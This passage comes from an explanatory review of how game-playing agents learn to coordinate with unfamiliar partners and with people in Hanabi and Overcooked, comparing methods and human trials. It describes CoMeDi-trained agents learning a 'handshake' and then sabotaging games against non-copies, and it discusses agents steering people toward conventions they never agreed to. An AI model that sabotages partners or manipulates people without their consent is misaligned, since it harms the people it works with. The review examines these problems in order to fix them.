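3. Start training π₁. Whenever a player is about to act, draw a possible hand from the belief model. This creates a *fictitious state*, which fits what the player has seen but usually differs from the real game.
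4. Apply the player's action in the fictitious state, let the partner reply using π₁, and estimate the score from there.
5. Adjust π₁ towards the actions that do well in these fictitious continuations.

Suppose a partner hints red only when the other player's newest card is playable. In ordinary self-play, playing the newest card after a red hint would always succeed, so the agent would learn to do it. In the fictitious states, the newest card is playable no more often than the literal content of the hint implies, so the agent gains nothing by learning this convention.

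Level 1, the first level, reads hints literally, which follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose a player's red card has a 20% chance of being playable. If the partner would hint red 90% of the time when the card is playable and 10% of the time when it isn't, the hint raises the chance to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or 69%. A partner who moves at random is equally likely to give the hint either way, so the chance stays at 20%. The player still learns that the card is red, because the rules guarantee that hints are true.

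Level 1 agents nevertheless give useful hints, because they expect their partners to make good use of literal information. This distinguishes the method from *cognitive hierarchies*, an older approach in which each level responds to the levels below it. At the first level of a cognitive hierarchy, the agent expects its partner's future moves to be random too. In the Cat and Dog game, this agent bails out, because a Bob who moves at random would make no use of even a clear view of the animal.

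With off-belief learning, Bob treats the light as uninformative and bails out when he sees it. So for Alice, signalling is worth 0.5 points, bailing out 1, and removing the wall 5. Hu and colleagues trained ten agents separately with each method. The off-belief agents removed the wall and scored 5 with each other, while the self-play agents scored 10 in about half their pairings and −10 in the rest.

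The program builds level 2 by repeating the procedure with level 1 as the base policy. Level 1 agents tend to share useful facts, so a level 2 agent infers more from a hint than its literal content. It can also learn something when a partner passes up a move that looked good. Level 3 uses level 2 as its base, and so on. Hu and colleagues proved that each base policy leads to exactly one next policy, but in practice small training errors can make the higher levels diverge.

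The table shows average scores in two-player Hanabi. A team that loses all its lives scores 0. The last column gives each agent's average score when paired with a *human proxy*, a model that imitates human play.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | With human proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-play** | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| **Other-Play** | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| **Off-belief, level 1** | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
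| **Off-belief, level 2** | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| **Off-belief, level 3** | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| **Off-belief, level 4** | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Agents that read hints literally can score almost 21 out of 25. Level 1 agents knew both the colour and the rank of more than 60% of the cards they played. They did slightly worse than Other-Play agents in cross-play but much better with the human proxy, so ranking the two methods by cross-play would have put them in the wrong order for play with people.

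The uniqueness proof covers only games in which players take turns. In the lever game, both players move at once, and off-belief learning reduces to self-play. Treating the moves as sequential, with the second player unable to see the first player's choice, doesn't help, because the second player assumes that the first chose at random. Each 1-point lever then looks worth 0.1 and the 0.9-point lever 0.09, so the agent avoids the only lever that strangers could agree on.

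### Rewarding random actions

A much simpler change can sometimes work as well. Many learning algorithms include a small bonus for acting unpredictably, which keeps agents exploring. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) made this bonus much larger than usual. The agents then spread their choices across equivalent actions for longer, so an accidental preference is less likely to become a convention. After training, the agents always take the action they rate highest.

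Forkel and colleagues proved that in an idealised version of training, a large enough bonus leads to the same policy from any starting point, and that this policy treats symmetric options alike. In two-player Hanabi, raising the bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 lifted the cross-play score of IPPO, the common self-play method, from 15.45 to 24.45, compared with 24.30 for their own implementation of off-belief learning. With four players, the larger bonus raised IPPO's score from 0.31 to 24.10. Much of self-play's poor performance with unfamiliar partners in Hanabi may therefore come from researchers setting the bonus too low.

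The method fails when good play requires a reliable partner. In one version of Cat and Dog, removing the wall loses 8 points, but Alice and Bob would still earn 2 points overall if Bob then guessed correctly. Bailing out earns only 1. But when the bonus is large enough to stop them from forming a code, Alice learns to bail out, because Bob acts too randomly in training for her to rely on him, even when he can see the animal. In Yokai, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could no longer learn to play well.

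### Joint attention

Removing arbitrary codes doesn't help two agents choose among equally good, indistinguishable options. People often solve this by looking at one option and checking that the other person is looking at it too. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) built a similar mechanism, MATE, on top of Other-Play.

Each MATE agent produces a map of the parts of the scene that its neural network weights most heavily. At every step, it receives its partner's previous map, translated into its own labels. It is also trained to attend to the objects its partner will attend to next. This training requires software that can detect the relevant objects.

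In the Card Alignment Game, two agents have seven steps to agree on one of five cards, and then each chooses privately. They score 1 if they choose the same card and 0 otherwise. In training, the program shuffles the cards' colours and positions separately for each agent. MATE averaged 0.82 in cross-play, where agents play with partners they did not train with. Self-play agents always matched their training partners but did no better than chance (0.2) in cross-play. Other-Play and the large randomness bonus also stayed at chance.

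These baselines were at a disadvantage because they received no information about the partner's attention. A version of MATE that exchanged maps but was not trained to focus on objects is a fairer comparison. It also stayed at chance, so exchanging maps was not enough without tying them to objects in the scene.

MATE's lead varied in more complex games. In a foraging game where two agents must pick up each apple together, it scored 0.446 in cross-play, compared with 0.229 for self-play. Benintendi and colleagues also tested MATE in an OvercookedV2 kitchen where only one cook sees the recipe. It scored 132, compared with 125 for the large randomness bonus, 117 for Other-Play and 104 for self-play. The standard error on the 125 was 14, so MATE's lead over that method could be due to chance.

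Changing what the agents saw seems to have mattered more than the choice of method. Other-Play scored only 47 in an earlier study that showed agents the kitchen as a fixed map. Benintendi and colleagues centred the view on the agent instead. They found that with the fixed map, agents developed codes based on position, which relabelling the ingredients did not affect.

All the partners in these tests were machines. A person does not send an attention map, so designers would have to estimate one, perhaps from the person's gaze, and find a way to show the person where the agent is attending.

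### State blocking

In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) prepare an agent for unfamiliar partners by exposing it to many ways of playing. They train partners that lose points for approaching certain states of the game, such as a particular position in a kitchen, and so find other ways to do the task. The main agent trains partly with copies of itself and partly with these partners, under the normal scoring rules and without knowing which states they avoid. As training goes on, the method penalizes essential states, such as picking up an ingredient, less often.

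One test puts four agents in the middle of a small grid and asks each to reach a different goal. There are 24 ways to assign the goals. State blocking scored 982 in self-play and 957 in cross-play. Five other methods scored above 940 in self-play but only between 77 and 236 in cross-play. The next table gives cross-play scores in Overcooked.

| Kitchen | Self-play training | Best other baseline | State blocking |
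|---|---|---|---|
| **Counter Circuit** | 32 | 107 | 168 |
| **Coordination Ring** | 41 | 175 | 316 |
| **Cramped Room** | 187 | 227 | 256 |
| **Forced Coordination** | 10 | 140 | 160 |

The blocked partners account for much of the gain. Without them, the Counter Circuit score fell from 168 to 38. But Kang and colleagues tuned their method separately for each environment and did not compare it with Other-Play or off-belief learning. Both games also let every player see everything. An agent can watch where its partner is heading and go somewhere else, but a Hanabi player can't see what a partner means by a hint.

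### When people already have a convention

People use arbitrary conventions all the time, and an agent that avoids them may work well with other agents but miss what people mean. Treutlein and colleagues describe robots that meet head-on and can swerve left, swerve right or slow down. Slowing down is sensible if neither robot knows which way the other will swerve, but it wastes time where everyone already passes on the right.

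Hanabi provides some evidence for this objection. Level 4 off-belief agents averaged 23.76 with each other but 16.76 with the human proxy. The proxy's own mistakes explain part of that drop. In three-player games, for which Hu and colleagues also report the proxy's score with copies of itself, the proxy averaged 17.46 with its copies and 14.09 with the best off-belief level, a smaller but still substantial difference. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) found that experienced players use hints about one card to convey something about another, which no off-belief level learned to do. These players belong to a community that publishes and teaches its conventions, so many people who know only the rules would also miss those meanings.

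Agents that read hints literally still do better than agents that read them through the wrong code. Level 1 agents scored 13.56 with the human proxy, while the self-play agents, which had elaborate codes of their own, scored 0.83. An agent that misses a signal to play a card usually just loses time, but one that sees a signal that isn't there may lose a life. Missing a signal can be just as harmful when it is a warning to keep a 5, because the deck has only one 5 of each colour and discarding it makes a perfect score impossible.

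An agent that avoids conventions can still give hints that people misread. A person who expects a single red hint to mean "play this card" may play it even if the agent meant only that the card is red. A literal hint is safe only with a partner who also reads it literally, so an agent that plays with people has to know how they will interpret its hints.

Off-belief learning could in principle account for this, because its base policy does not have to be random. If the base policy were an accurate model of human play, an agent would interpret past actions as people mean them. An agent cannot derive that model from the rules of the game, so it would have to come from data on how people play.

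## Training experiments: learning many conventions or copying human ones

An agent can prepare for the conventions its partners may follow instead of avoiding conventions. A robot that has practised with partners who pass on the left and others who pass on the right can watch a stranger briefly and then choose the matching side.

### The two-step recipe

Most methods of this kind have two steps. Designers first build a set of partners, P, that do the task in different ways. They then freeze those partners and train one agent as a best response to the whole set:

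π* = argmax_π E[J(π, π′)], with π′ drawn at random from P.

J is again the pair's average score. The partners no longer learn, so the agent must do all the adapting. It usually has a memory, so it can infer what kind of partner it has from the game so far.

The recipe helps only if the game lasts long enough for the agent to use that memory. If a partner is equally likely to pull any of ten levers and the game lasts one round, no policy can average more than 0.1. If the game lasts 20 rounds and the partner never changes lever, an agent can copy the partner's first pull in every later round and average a total of 19.1. The result is therefore closer to ad hoc teamwork than to zero-shot coordination as Hu and colleagues define it. It also depends entirely on which partners are in P.

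### Past versions and incompatible partners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) introduced Fictitious Co-Play in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They filled P with ordinary self-play agents, training 32 from different random seeds and keeping three versions of each: untrained, half-trained and fully trained. Agents from different seeds learn different conventions, such as which way to walk round a counter, and keeping the earlier versions adds a range of skill levels.

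The next table shows the average number of soups delivered per game across five Overcooked kitchens for the full method and two variants that leave out the earlier versions. One of these variants instead varies the design of the partners' neural networks.

| Test partner | Fictitious Co-Play | Finished partners only | Finished partners with varied designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human proxy** | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
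| **New self-play agents** | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| **Untrained agents** | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Practice with less skilled partners made a large difference, even when the test partner was skilled. Variety among 32 fully trained agents was not enough by itself.

Fictitious Co-Play became a standard baseline, and later work looked for better sources of variety. Different seeds do not guarantee different conventions. Two agents may take different routes through a kitchen but divide the work in the same way, and a measure that only compares their moves will count them as diverse. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, instead count two conventions as different if their players score badly together. Their method, CoMeDi, trains one convention at a time, and each new policy π minimises

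−J(π, π) + αJ(π, π*) − βJ_M(π, π*),

where π* is the earlier convention that works best with π, and α and β are adjustable weights. The first term rewards good self-play and the second penalises success with π*.

An agent trained on those two terms alone would learn sabotage. It can put a plate in an odd place at the start of the game and see whether its partner picks it up. If the partner does, it must be a copy, and the agent cooperates. If not, the agent ruins the game to keep the cross-play score low. Sarkar and colleagues call this a *handshake*. The third term, J_M, is the score in *mixed-play*, which makes handshakes unreliable. Each mixed-play game opens with a random mixture of moves from self-play and cross-play, then switches without notice to self-play under the normal scoring rules. An agent whose handshake has failed may still be about to earn points, so it no longer benefits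 from sabotage.

Sarkar and colleagues tested this in a game where two players on a line of five positions try to land on the same one. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large loss. Without mixed-play, a player using the second convention stepped off in 16% of games with a player using the first. With β at 0.5, that player never stepped off, and the second convention's self-play score rose from 1.62 to the maximum of 2. A β of 1 was too high, because the second convention was no longer very different from the first, and 24% of games between them earned a perfect score.

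### Partners from a generative model

Even a varied pool of partners has gaps. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) introduced GAMMA, which fills them with a generative model. One part of the model compresses the record of a game into a short list of numbers, z. The other predicts a player's next move from z and the game so far. Each new z produces a new partner, and some blend strategies from the original pool. Designers can train the model on simulated games and then fine-tune it on a small number of games played by humans.

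GAMMA draws z at random, so the agent spends much of its training on partners it can already handle. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, added a second network, the adversary, which searches for values of z that expose the agent's weaknesses. They call the method GOAT. The adversary maximises *regret*, the gap between how well a partner does with a copy of itself and how well it does with the agent:

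regret = J(partner, partner) − J(partner, agent).

Regret works better here than looking for the lowest score. When Chaudhary and colleagues trained the adversary to minimise the score, it mostly chose useless partners, such as one that stood still in a corner. Such a partner also scores nothing with a copy of itself, so its regret is zero and an adversary that maximises regret has no reason to choose it. Keeping the generative model frozen also prevents the adversary from creating saboteurs. With a human proxy in two kitchens, GOAT learned faster and reached higher scores than four other methods, including GAMMA and Fictitious Co-Play.

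Maximizing regret may lead the adversary to neglect beginners, though. Fictitious Co-Play agents delivered 8.6 soups per game with an untrained partner, while two untrained agents would deliver almost none. Regret for such a partner would be negative, so the adversary would avoid the kind of partner that Strouse and colleagues found useful.

### Many kitchens, one partner

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, varied the task instead of the partner. Their agent trains only with copies of itself, but in a new environment each time. It maximises

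E[S(π, π, m)],

where m is a randomly generated task and S is the score in it. This removes the cost of training a pool of partners for every task.

The first test of Cross-Environment Cooperation used a small game where two agents must reach different goal squares. A perfectly adaptive agent would score 0.955. Agents trained this way averaged 0.931 with partners from other training runs, on a layout none of them had seen. Fictitious Co-Play agents could coordinate with new partners on the layout they had trained on but failed when the goals moved.

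Jha and colleagues wrote a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable Overcooked kitchens and trained agents on its output, leaving out the five standard kitchens. In cross-play on those five, their agents still scored higher than self-play and Fictitious Co-Play agents that had trained there. The agents also beat E3T, a method that adds randomness to the partner's moves and trains the agent to predict them. On 100 new kitchens, Fictitious Co-Play and E3T scored zero. Training the new agents for another 100 million steps on a single standard kitchen raised their scores there but lowered them in unfamiliar kitchens.

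Self-play fails in a single kitchen but works here, probably because a convention such as "leave the onion on the third counter from the left" is useless once the counters move. Changing the kitchen then has a similar effect to relabelling colours in Other-Play. Neither would remove a habit that works everywhere, such as always walking clockwise. To check that a shared habit did not explain the cross-play scores, Jha and colleagues also paired agents from different methods. They then simulated designers who keep switching to whichever method scores best across these pairings, and the designers moved towards Cross-Environment Cooperation or its fine-tuned version.

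### Copying people

None of these methods needs records of human play. The most direct way to use such records is *behavioural cloning*, which trains a network to predict what a person did in each recorded situation and uses those predictions as a policy. Carroll and colleagues cloned human Overcooked players and trained an agent as a best response to the clone, so P contained a single, human-like partner.

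Strouse and colleagues found that an agent trained this way did better with a human proxy than a self-play agent did, but worse than a Fictitious Co-Play agent, even though only the cloning method had used a human-like partner in training. But they had recorded just five human games per kitchen and divided them between the training clone and the test clone, so more data might have changed the ranking.

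*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared games played by clones and by people in three kitchens and found that the clones reproduced only part of the range of human play.

A clone has to learn both the task and the convention from the same records. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, separated the two. Their agent learns the task through self-play and uses a few observed actions only to choose among conventions. In effect it maximises

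J + λ Σ log π(a | s),

where J is its score in self-play, the sum runs over observed pairs of a situation s and the action a that someone took in it, and λ sets the weight of the observations. For a simplified learning rule and a certain class of games, they proved that such observations never make training less likely to reach the right convention and can make it more likely.

They tested the method in three games:

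- **Traffic.** Ten agents cross a grid, earning 1 point per goal and losing 5 per collision. Separate training runs settled on driving on the left or on the right. Twenty observed actions, two per driver, were enough for a newcomer to learn the local side. Cloning from the same 20 actions failed.
- **Language.** A speaker uses 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach, which allows 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 different codes. Cloning worked for the speaker, who only has to match symbols to landmarks. It failed badly for the listener, who also has to learn to move.
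- **Stag hunt.** Two agents on a grid can collect plants alone for 1 point, or catch a stag together for 5 points each. In 40 runs, self-play never learned to hunt the stag. With a moderate number of observations from stag hunters, agents often did.

The traffic result shows that an agent may need little data when training has already narrowed the possibilities to two. However, the established drivers, speakers and hunters were all trained agents with stable, consistent conventions. Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that future partners are playing some equilibrium, but people are often less consistent.

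### Agreeing in words before play

People often settle a convention by talking about it first. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (Hu and Sadigh, 2023) lets a person settle one in words before an agent's training begins. In its example game, each of five balls is worth either 1 point or −1. Alice can see the values and says a number. Bob, who can't see them, either picks up a ball or ends the game. Each ball he picks up is put back with its value set to −1. Many codes would earn a perfect score, but a person would expect Bob to pick up the ball Alice names and to end the game when she repeats a number.

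The person gives an instruction such as "select the same number as Alice". A language model reads it together with a description of the current situation and estimates how well each action a fits, written p(a). The agent then chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(a) + λ log p(a),

where Q(a) is the score it has learned to expect from that action. The instruction breaks ties between equally good codes, and training works out the rest. This division of labour matters because a mid-sized language model given the instruction alone couldn't work out when Bob should stop. In Hanabi, different instructions produced agents that were equally strong but played differently.

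The instruction stays fixed during training, so someone who wants a different convention needs a different agent. *Efficient Human-AI Coordination via Preparatory Language-based Convention* describes a more flexible approach, in which a language model drafts a plan just before play. The model receives the task, the person's preferences and the number of players, then assigns roles and actions to everyone, and the person can ask for changes. In Overcooked with a human proxy, this approach did better than the trained agents used for comparison.

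Talking once before a repeated game may raise cooperation about as much as talking before every round. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), a single exchange of messages with a chatbot before a repeated prisoner's dilemma raised cooperation from 49% to 84%, and talking before every round added less than one percentage point.

### ConventionPlay

An agent trained with partners that never change how they play learns to follow them, because its best response is to work out their convention and join in, even if that convention is a poor way to do the task. But some partners know several conventions and would switch to a better one. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) trains an agent to find out which kind of partner it has and to lead when it can.

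The first step is to discover what conventions exist. They train 30 or 40 self-play agents from different seeds, pair each with every other and record the scores in a cross-play table X. Agents with the same convention succeed and fail with the same partners, so they have similar rows. For example, three agents that pull levers 2, 7 and 7 have the rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The similarity of two rows is

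exp(−‖Xᵢ − Xⱼ‖²),

where the double bars mean the distance between them. This gives 1 for the last two agents and 0.05 for the first agent with either of the others. A clustering algorithm then groups similar agents, and each group counts as a convention. The designers have to say how many groups to look for.

Grouping also corrects a bias in P. Self-play finds some conventions more often than others, so a best response to the ungrouped population may neglect the rare ones. In a game built to exaggerate this problem, first choosing a convention at random and then choosing an agent that follows it raised scores by up to 40%.

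Sriraman and colleagues then build three levels of agents:

- **Level 0** agents follow one convention and expect their partner to do the same. These are the original self-play agents.
- **Level 1** agents can adapt, but only within a limited set of conventions. Each is a best response to level 0 agents from at least two conventions, but never from all of them.
- **Level 2** is the final agent, a best response to levels 0 and 1 together.

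If conventions were languages, a level 0 agent would speak only French, and a level 1 agent might speak French and Spanish but not German. The level 2 agent learns, without a separate rule for when to lead, to try a better convention briefly and give in if its partner doesn't follow. It learns this because holding out for a better convention wastes time with a level 0 partner but can succeed with a level 1 partner, and at first the agent can't tell the two apart.

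The experiments use three test tasks. In the *matrix game*, two agents choose among eight actions for 20 rounds, score when their choices match, and see their partner's last three actions. In *rendezvous*, they must meet at one of six landmarks. In *Task-Relay*, they build an object together by one of five methods, taking turns to hold it and preparing tools in between. Each task has a version where all conventions earn the same reward, one where some earn more, and one where each earns a different amount.

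The baselines were Fictitious Co-Play, CoMeDi, two other ways of diversifying level 0 partners (LIPO and MEP), and SyKLRBR, a hierarchy whose adaptive agents train with every convention. Sriraman and colleagues tested all of them with fixed partners and two kinds of adaptive partner. One kind was trained like level 1, and the other followed hand-written rules, such as playing a default action until the tested agent plays the one alternative the partner knows, then copying the agent. The table covers the task versions in which every convention has a different value. Scores are percentages of each task's range, and even perfect play would score below 100 because many partners can't follow the best convention.

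| Task | Test partner | Best baseline | ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Matrix game** | Fixed | 37.4 | 36.6 |
| **Matrix game** | Adaptive, trained | 48.1 | 52.6 |
| **Matrix game** | Adaptive, hand-written | 15.9 | 17.2 |
| **Rendezvous** | Fixed | 56.5 | 60.6 |
| **Rendezvous** | Adaptive, trained | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| **Rendezvous** | Adaptive, hand-written | 27.9 | 36.6 |
| **Task-Relay** | Fixed | 44.3 | 44.7 |
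| **Task-Relay** | Adaptive, trained | 14.5 | 53.7 |
| **Task-Relay** | Adaptive, hand-written | 24.8 | 58.6 |

ConventionPlay scored higher than the other methods with adaptive partners in all three tasks. The gap was largest in Task-Relay, where two followers can each wait for the other to commit. SyKLRBR scored only 3 there with trained adaptive partners. The scores are averages over five training runs, and some baselines varied widely between runs.

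Trying to lead can lower scores when a partner never switches conventions. When a partner in the matrix game stuck to the worst convention, most baselines adopted it within one to three rounds, while ConventionPlay took three to six. Sriraman and colleagues put the loss with fixed partners at 0–5% when conventions differ in value, but it was larger in the version of Task-Relay where only some conventions are worth more, with ConventionPlay scoring 74 and the best baseline 81. When all conventions were worth the same, leading had little benefit, and ConventionPlay often matched the best baseline or scored somewhat lower.

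### What simulated partners may leave out

All the partners in the ConventionPlay tests were programs, and their conventions came from the same short list that the agent had trained on. The tests therefore don't show what happens when a partner has a convention that self-play never found. Clustering can't help, because it only sorts the agents it is given. A generative model can blend strategies from its training data, but it isn't trained to produce one that is very different from all of them.

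Hu and Sadigh argue that the whole two-step recipe has this problem, because it works only if the training algorithm produces something close to what people prefer, and nothing in the recipe ensures this. They add that an agent trained to respond best to every possible code may need many games to identify a person's code, while the person is also adapting to the agent.

Simulated variety can also include conventions that people rarely use. Sarkar and colleagues generated eight conventions for the Coordination Ring kitchen and checked which ones best matched the situations that arose when 25 people played with their agent. Three of the eight were never the best match. The ordinary self-play convention was the closest match for 20 of the 25, though nobody followed any convention perfectly. ConventionPlay gives every convention equal weight, which is sensible when designers know nothing about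 their users. Even a small sample of human play would help designers give more weight to common conventions while keeping some practice with rare ones.

### When to steer someone away from their convention

Suppose a person and an agent have T rounds left, and the person's convention pays v per round. A better one pays V, but trying to introduce it means k rounds of failed coordination, each losing L. Let p be the probability that the person then switches. If not, the agent returns to the old convention. Trying is worthwhile on average when

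p > k(v + L) / ((T − k)(V − v)).

With 20 rounds left, three rounds of trying, v = 5 and V = 10, trying is worthwhile only if p is above 0.18 when failed rounds carry no extra penalty, or above 0.53 when each carries a penalty of 10. If the penalty is more than about 23 per round, trying isn't worthwhile at any p. The ConventionPlay agent learned to probe in tasks where a failed attempt mainly wastes time, so holding out for several rounds would be a bad habit in traffic or surgery.

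This calculation also assumes that the score captures everything the person cares about. But switching takes effort, and the person may still use the old convention with everyone else. A cook who learns a faster routine from a robot may then collide with human colleagues who use the old one. The programs used as adaptive partners have no other colleagues and switch without effort, so an agent trained with them will tend to steer people toward new conventions too readily.

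People may also object to how an agent steers them. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained Overcooked agents to influence their partners using records of human play, even though the records contained no examples of deliberate, successful influence. In some of the recorded games, one player got a small bonus for moving ingredients to the counters, without the other player knowing. An agent can learn from such data how people react to a partner's moves, but not whether they would have agreed to be steered.

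If the agent can use language, it can propose the better convention before acting on it. A proposal takes one sentence instead of several rounds of failed coordination, so k in the formula is close to zero. It also gives the person a chance to explain why they do things their way, which the agent might not learn from their moves.

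## Experiments with people and trained game-playing agents

People act more slowly than the programs that agents train with, and their habits do not come from training runs. Researchers have therefore tested several of the methods above with people, nearly always in Overcooked or Hanabi.

### The first trials in Overcooked

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues compared agents trained without human data, either by self-play or in a group of agents that learned together, with agents trained to play well with a model of human behaviour. When the partner was a human model, the agents trained without human data did significantly worse than the others. The pattern was the same with real people, but weaker.

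Carroll and colleagues also tested a planning program that used a model of human play to predict its partner's moves. The model helped only when the partner followed it exactly, which no real person does, so a weaker effect with people makes sense. The researchers concluded that the gains came from agents adapting to how their partner played.

Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people through Prolific, a website where people do paid research tasks. After a tutorial, each person played 20 one-minute games with a changing mix of agents and kitchens. After every second game, they said which of their last two partners they preferred.

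Teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered the most soups. Agents trained with a clone of human players did better than self-play agents, and Fictitious Co-Play did significantly worse without the half-trained and untrained partners in its pool. These results matched those with a human proxy. But Strouse and colleagues chose which agents to try with people based on tests with programs, so they could have missed an agent that did badly with programs but would have done well with people.

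The participants also preferred Fictitious Co-Play to every alternative. Of two weaker agents, they significantly preferred the one trained with the human clone to the one trained in a group of agents that learned together. This was less expected, because the two agents' teams delivered similar numbers of soups.

The recordings give some clues about what people liked. The Fictitious Co-Play agent spent 35% of its time moving, and it moved more than the other agents in four of the five kitchens, perhaps because it got stuck behind people less often. It also used both pots about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one. One participant wrote that some partners moved around them while others "seemed to get stuck until I moved out of their way".

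### Similar scores and different preferences in Hanabi

*Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that pairs of people playing Hanabi on the website Hanab.live average 17 points out of 25, while the best rule-based agents average 15 when paired with people. These agents follow hand-written rules and model how a person will interpret a hint. The people in the two groups may differ in skill, so the averages are only roughly comparable.

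*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* describes a 2021 experiment in which Siu, Peña and colleagues paired 29 people with SmartBot, a rule-based agent, and with an agent trained by Other-Play. The participants did not know which agent they were playing with. According to the news site OpenGov Asia, the Other-Play agent had earlier achieved the highest Hanabi score ever recorded between two AI agents that had not played together before.

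SmartBot's and the Other-Play agent's scores with people did not differ statistically. Even so, Siu and colleagues found that participants clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every subjective measure and generally viewed the Other-Play agent negatively. With only 29 people, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in score, but a difference too small to detect seems unlikely to explain such one-sided ratings.

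This does not mean that people dislike learned agents in general, because SmartBot and the Other-Play agent differ both in their conventions and in how they were built, and an experiment with one agent of each kind can't separate the two. A larger experiment by the same group makes a general dislike unlikely. In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) measured a range of agents without people, then had 241 people play with them and rate them. The game score only weakly predicted the ratings. Agents trained by off-belief learning, which are also learned, were among the best rated, and they had done better than Other-Play agents when paired with a human proxy.

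### Trials of newer methods

Sarkar and colleagues tested CoMeDi with 25 people in the Coordination Ring kitchen. Its average score was 3.68, compared with 2.48 for a version without mixed-play and 2.08 for self-play. A fourth agent, trained with partners that differed in their moves but not necessarily in their conventions, scored 2.24. People also rated CoMeDi best on every survey question. They complained that the self-play agent and the fourth agent blocked their way or "just stood around the onions and did nothing".

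Participants paired with an expert human player averaged 3.25, so CoMeDi did better than the expert in this kitchen. The evidence for that difference (p = 0.045) is much weaker than the evidence that CoMeDi beat the other agents (p < 0.001).

*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* reports a larger trial, of GAMMA, with 80 people recruited through Prolific. It tested whether a generative model is a better source of training partners than the simulated agents it learned from. Chaudhary and colleagues, who developed GOAT, say that GAMMA had the best results with people until GOAT.

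Chaudhary and colleagues had 40 people each play six rounds, with a different agent in each round. The rounds took place in Counter Circuit and a harder kitchen called Multi-Strategy Counter, where cooks can make soup from onions or tomatoes. In the harder kitchen, GOAT scored 38% more than the previous best method. In Counter Circuit, it did not differ significantly from GAMMA or MEP, a method that trains with a deliberately varied pool of partners. In both kitchens, GOAT had beaten the other methods trained on simulated partners when paired with the human proxy.

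Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that the leading agents were already close to the best possible score in Counter Circuit. This could also explain why the results with the proxy were different, because a better agent has more room to raise the score when its partner is a proxy that plays worse than people.

The significance tests call for some caution. One p-value for the harder kitchen is about 10⁻¹⁸⁰, which is not credible for 40 people who each played one round with each agent. The test probably counted pieces of the same game as independent observations. The 38% gain is more informative, but it is unclear how precise that estimate is. People found GOAT about as frustrating as the other agents, even though it seemed more adaptable to them in the harder kitchen.

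Jha and colleagues tested Cross-Environment Cooperation with 80 people, 40 in each of two kitchens, Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring. Their agent had never trained in either kitchen, yet it scored significantly more with people than a Fictitious Co-Play agent that had. It scored less with people than E3T, which it had beaten in cross-play between agents. A version with extra training in each kitchen also scored less than E3T, so lack of practice in the test kitchens does not fully explain the gap.

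People, however, rated Cross-Environment Cooperation above every other method across seven questions, including how well it adapted and how little it frustrated them. The version with extra training also received higher ratings than E3T, and the difference was statistically significant. People were most frustrated by agents that had trained in one kitchen and played in another.

Two other trials favoured the method their designers had proposed. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, recruited 130 people to test COLE, which concentrates an agent's training on partners it coordinates with poorly. People preferred COLE to the alternatives, as its results with a human proxy had suggested. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) introduced CECP, which combines varied partners with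 varied kitchens. In a trial with 73 people and the same two kitchens that Jha and colleagues used, CECP did better than five other methods, including Cross-Environment Cooperation, CoMeDi and Fictitious Co-Play.

The next table compares results from simulation with results from people.

| Trial | In simulation | With people |
|---|---|---|
| **Strouse and colleagues** | Fictitious Co-Play first, clone-trained agent second, self-play behind | Same order |
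| **Siu and colleagues, 2021** | Other-Play agent set a record with an unfamiliar AI partner | Score similar to SmartBot's, much worse ratings |
| **Chaudhary and colleagues, harder kitchen** | GOAT first | GOAT first |
| **Chaudhary and colleagues, Counter Circuit** | GOAT first | No clear difference between GOAT, GAMMA and MEP |
| **Jha and colleagues** | Cross-Environment Cooperation ahead of E3T | E3T ahead on score, behind on ratings |

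Simulation correctly predicted large differences between methods, such as the weakness of ordinary self-play. It was less reliable at ranking the leading methods, which is usually what designers want to know. The two clearest mismatches between simulated and human results, in the trials by Siu and colleagues and by Jha and colleagues, both involve cross-play between machines. Simulation with a human proxy was more accurate, though it suggested that GOAT led in Counter Circuit, which trials with people did not confirm.

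### Acting at a human pace

Strouse and colleagues noticed that people stood still for much of each game, behavior that a self-play agent rarely encounters in a partner. The games ran at five steps per second, and few people can make a useful decision that often. An agent can, so the two may follow different conventions for timing even if they divide the tasks the same way.

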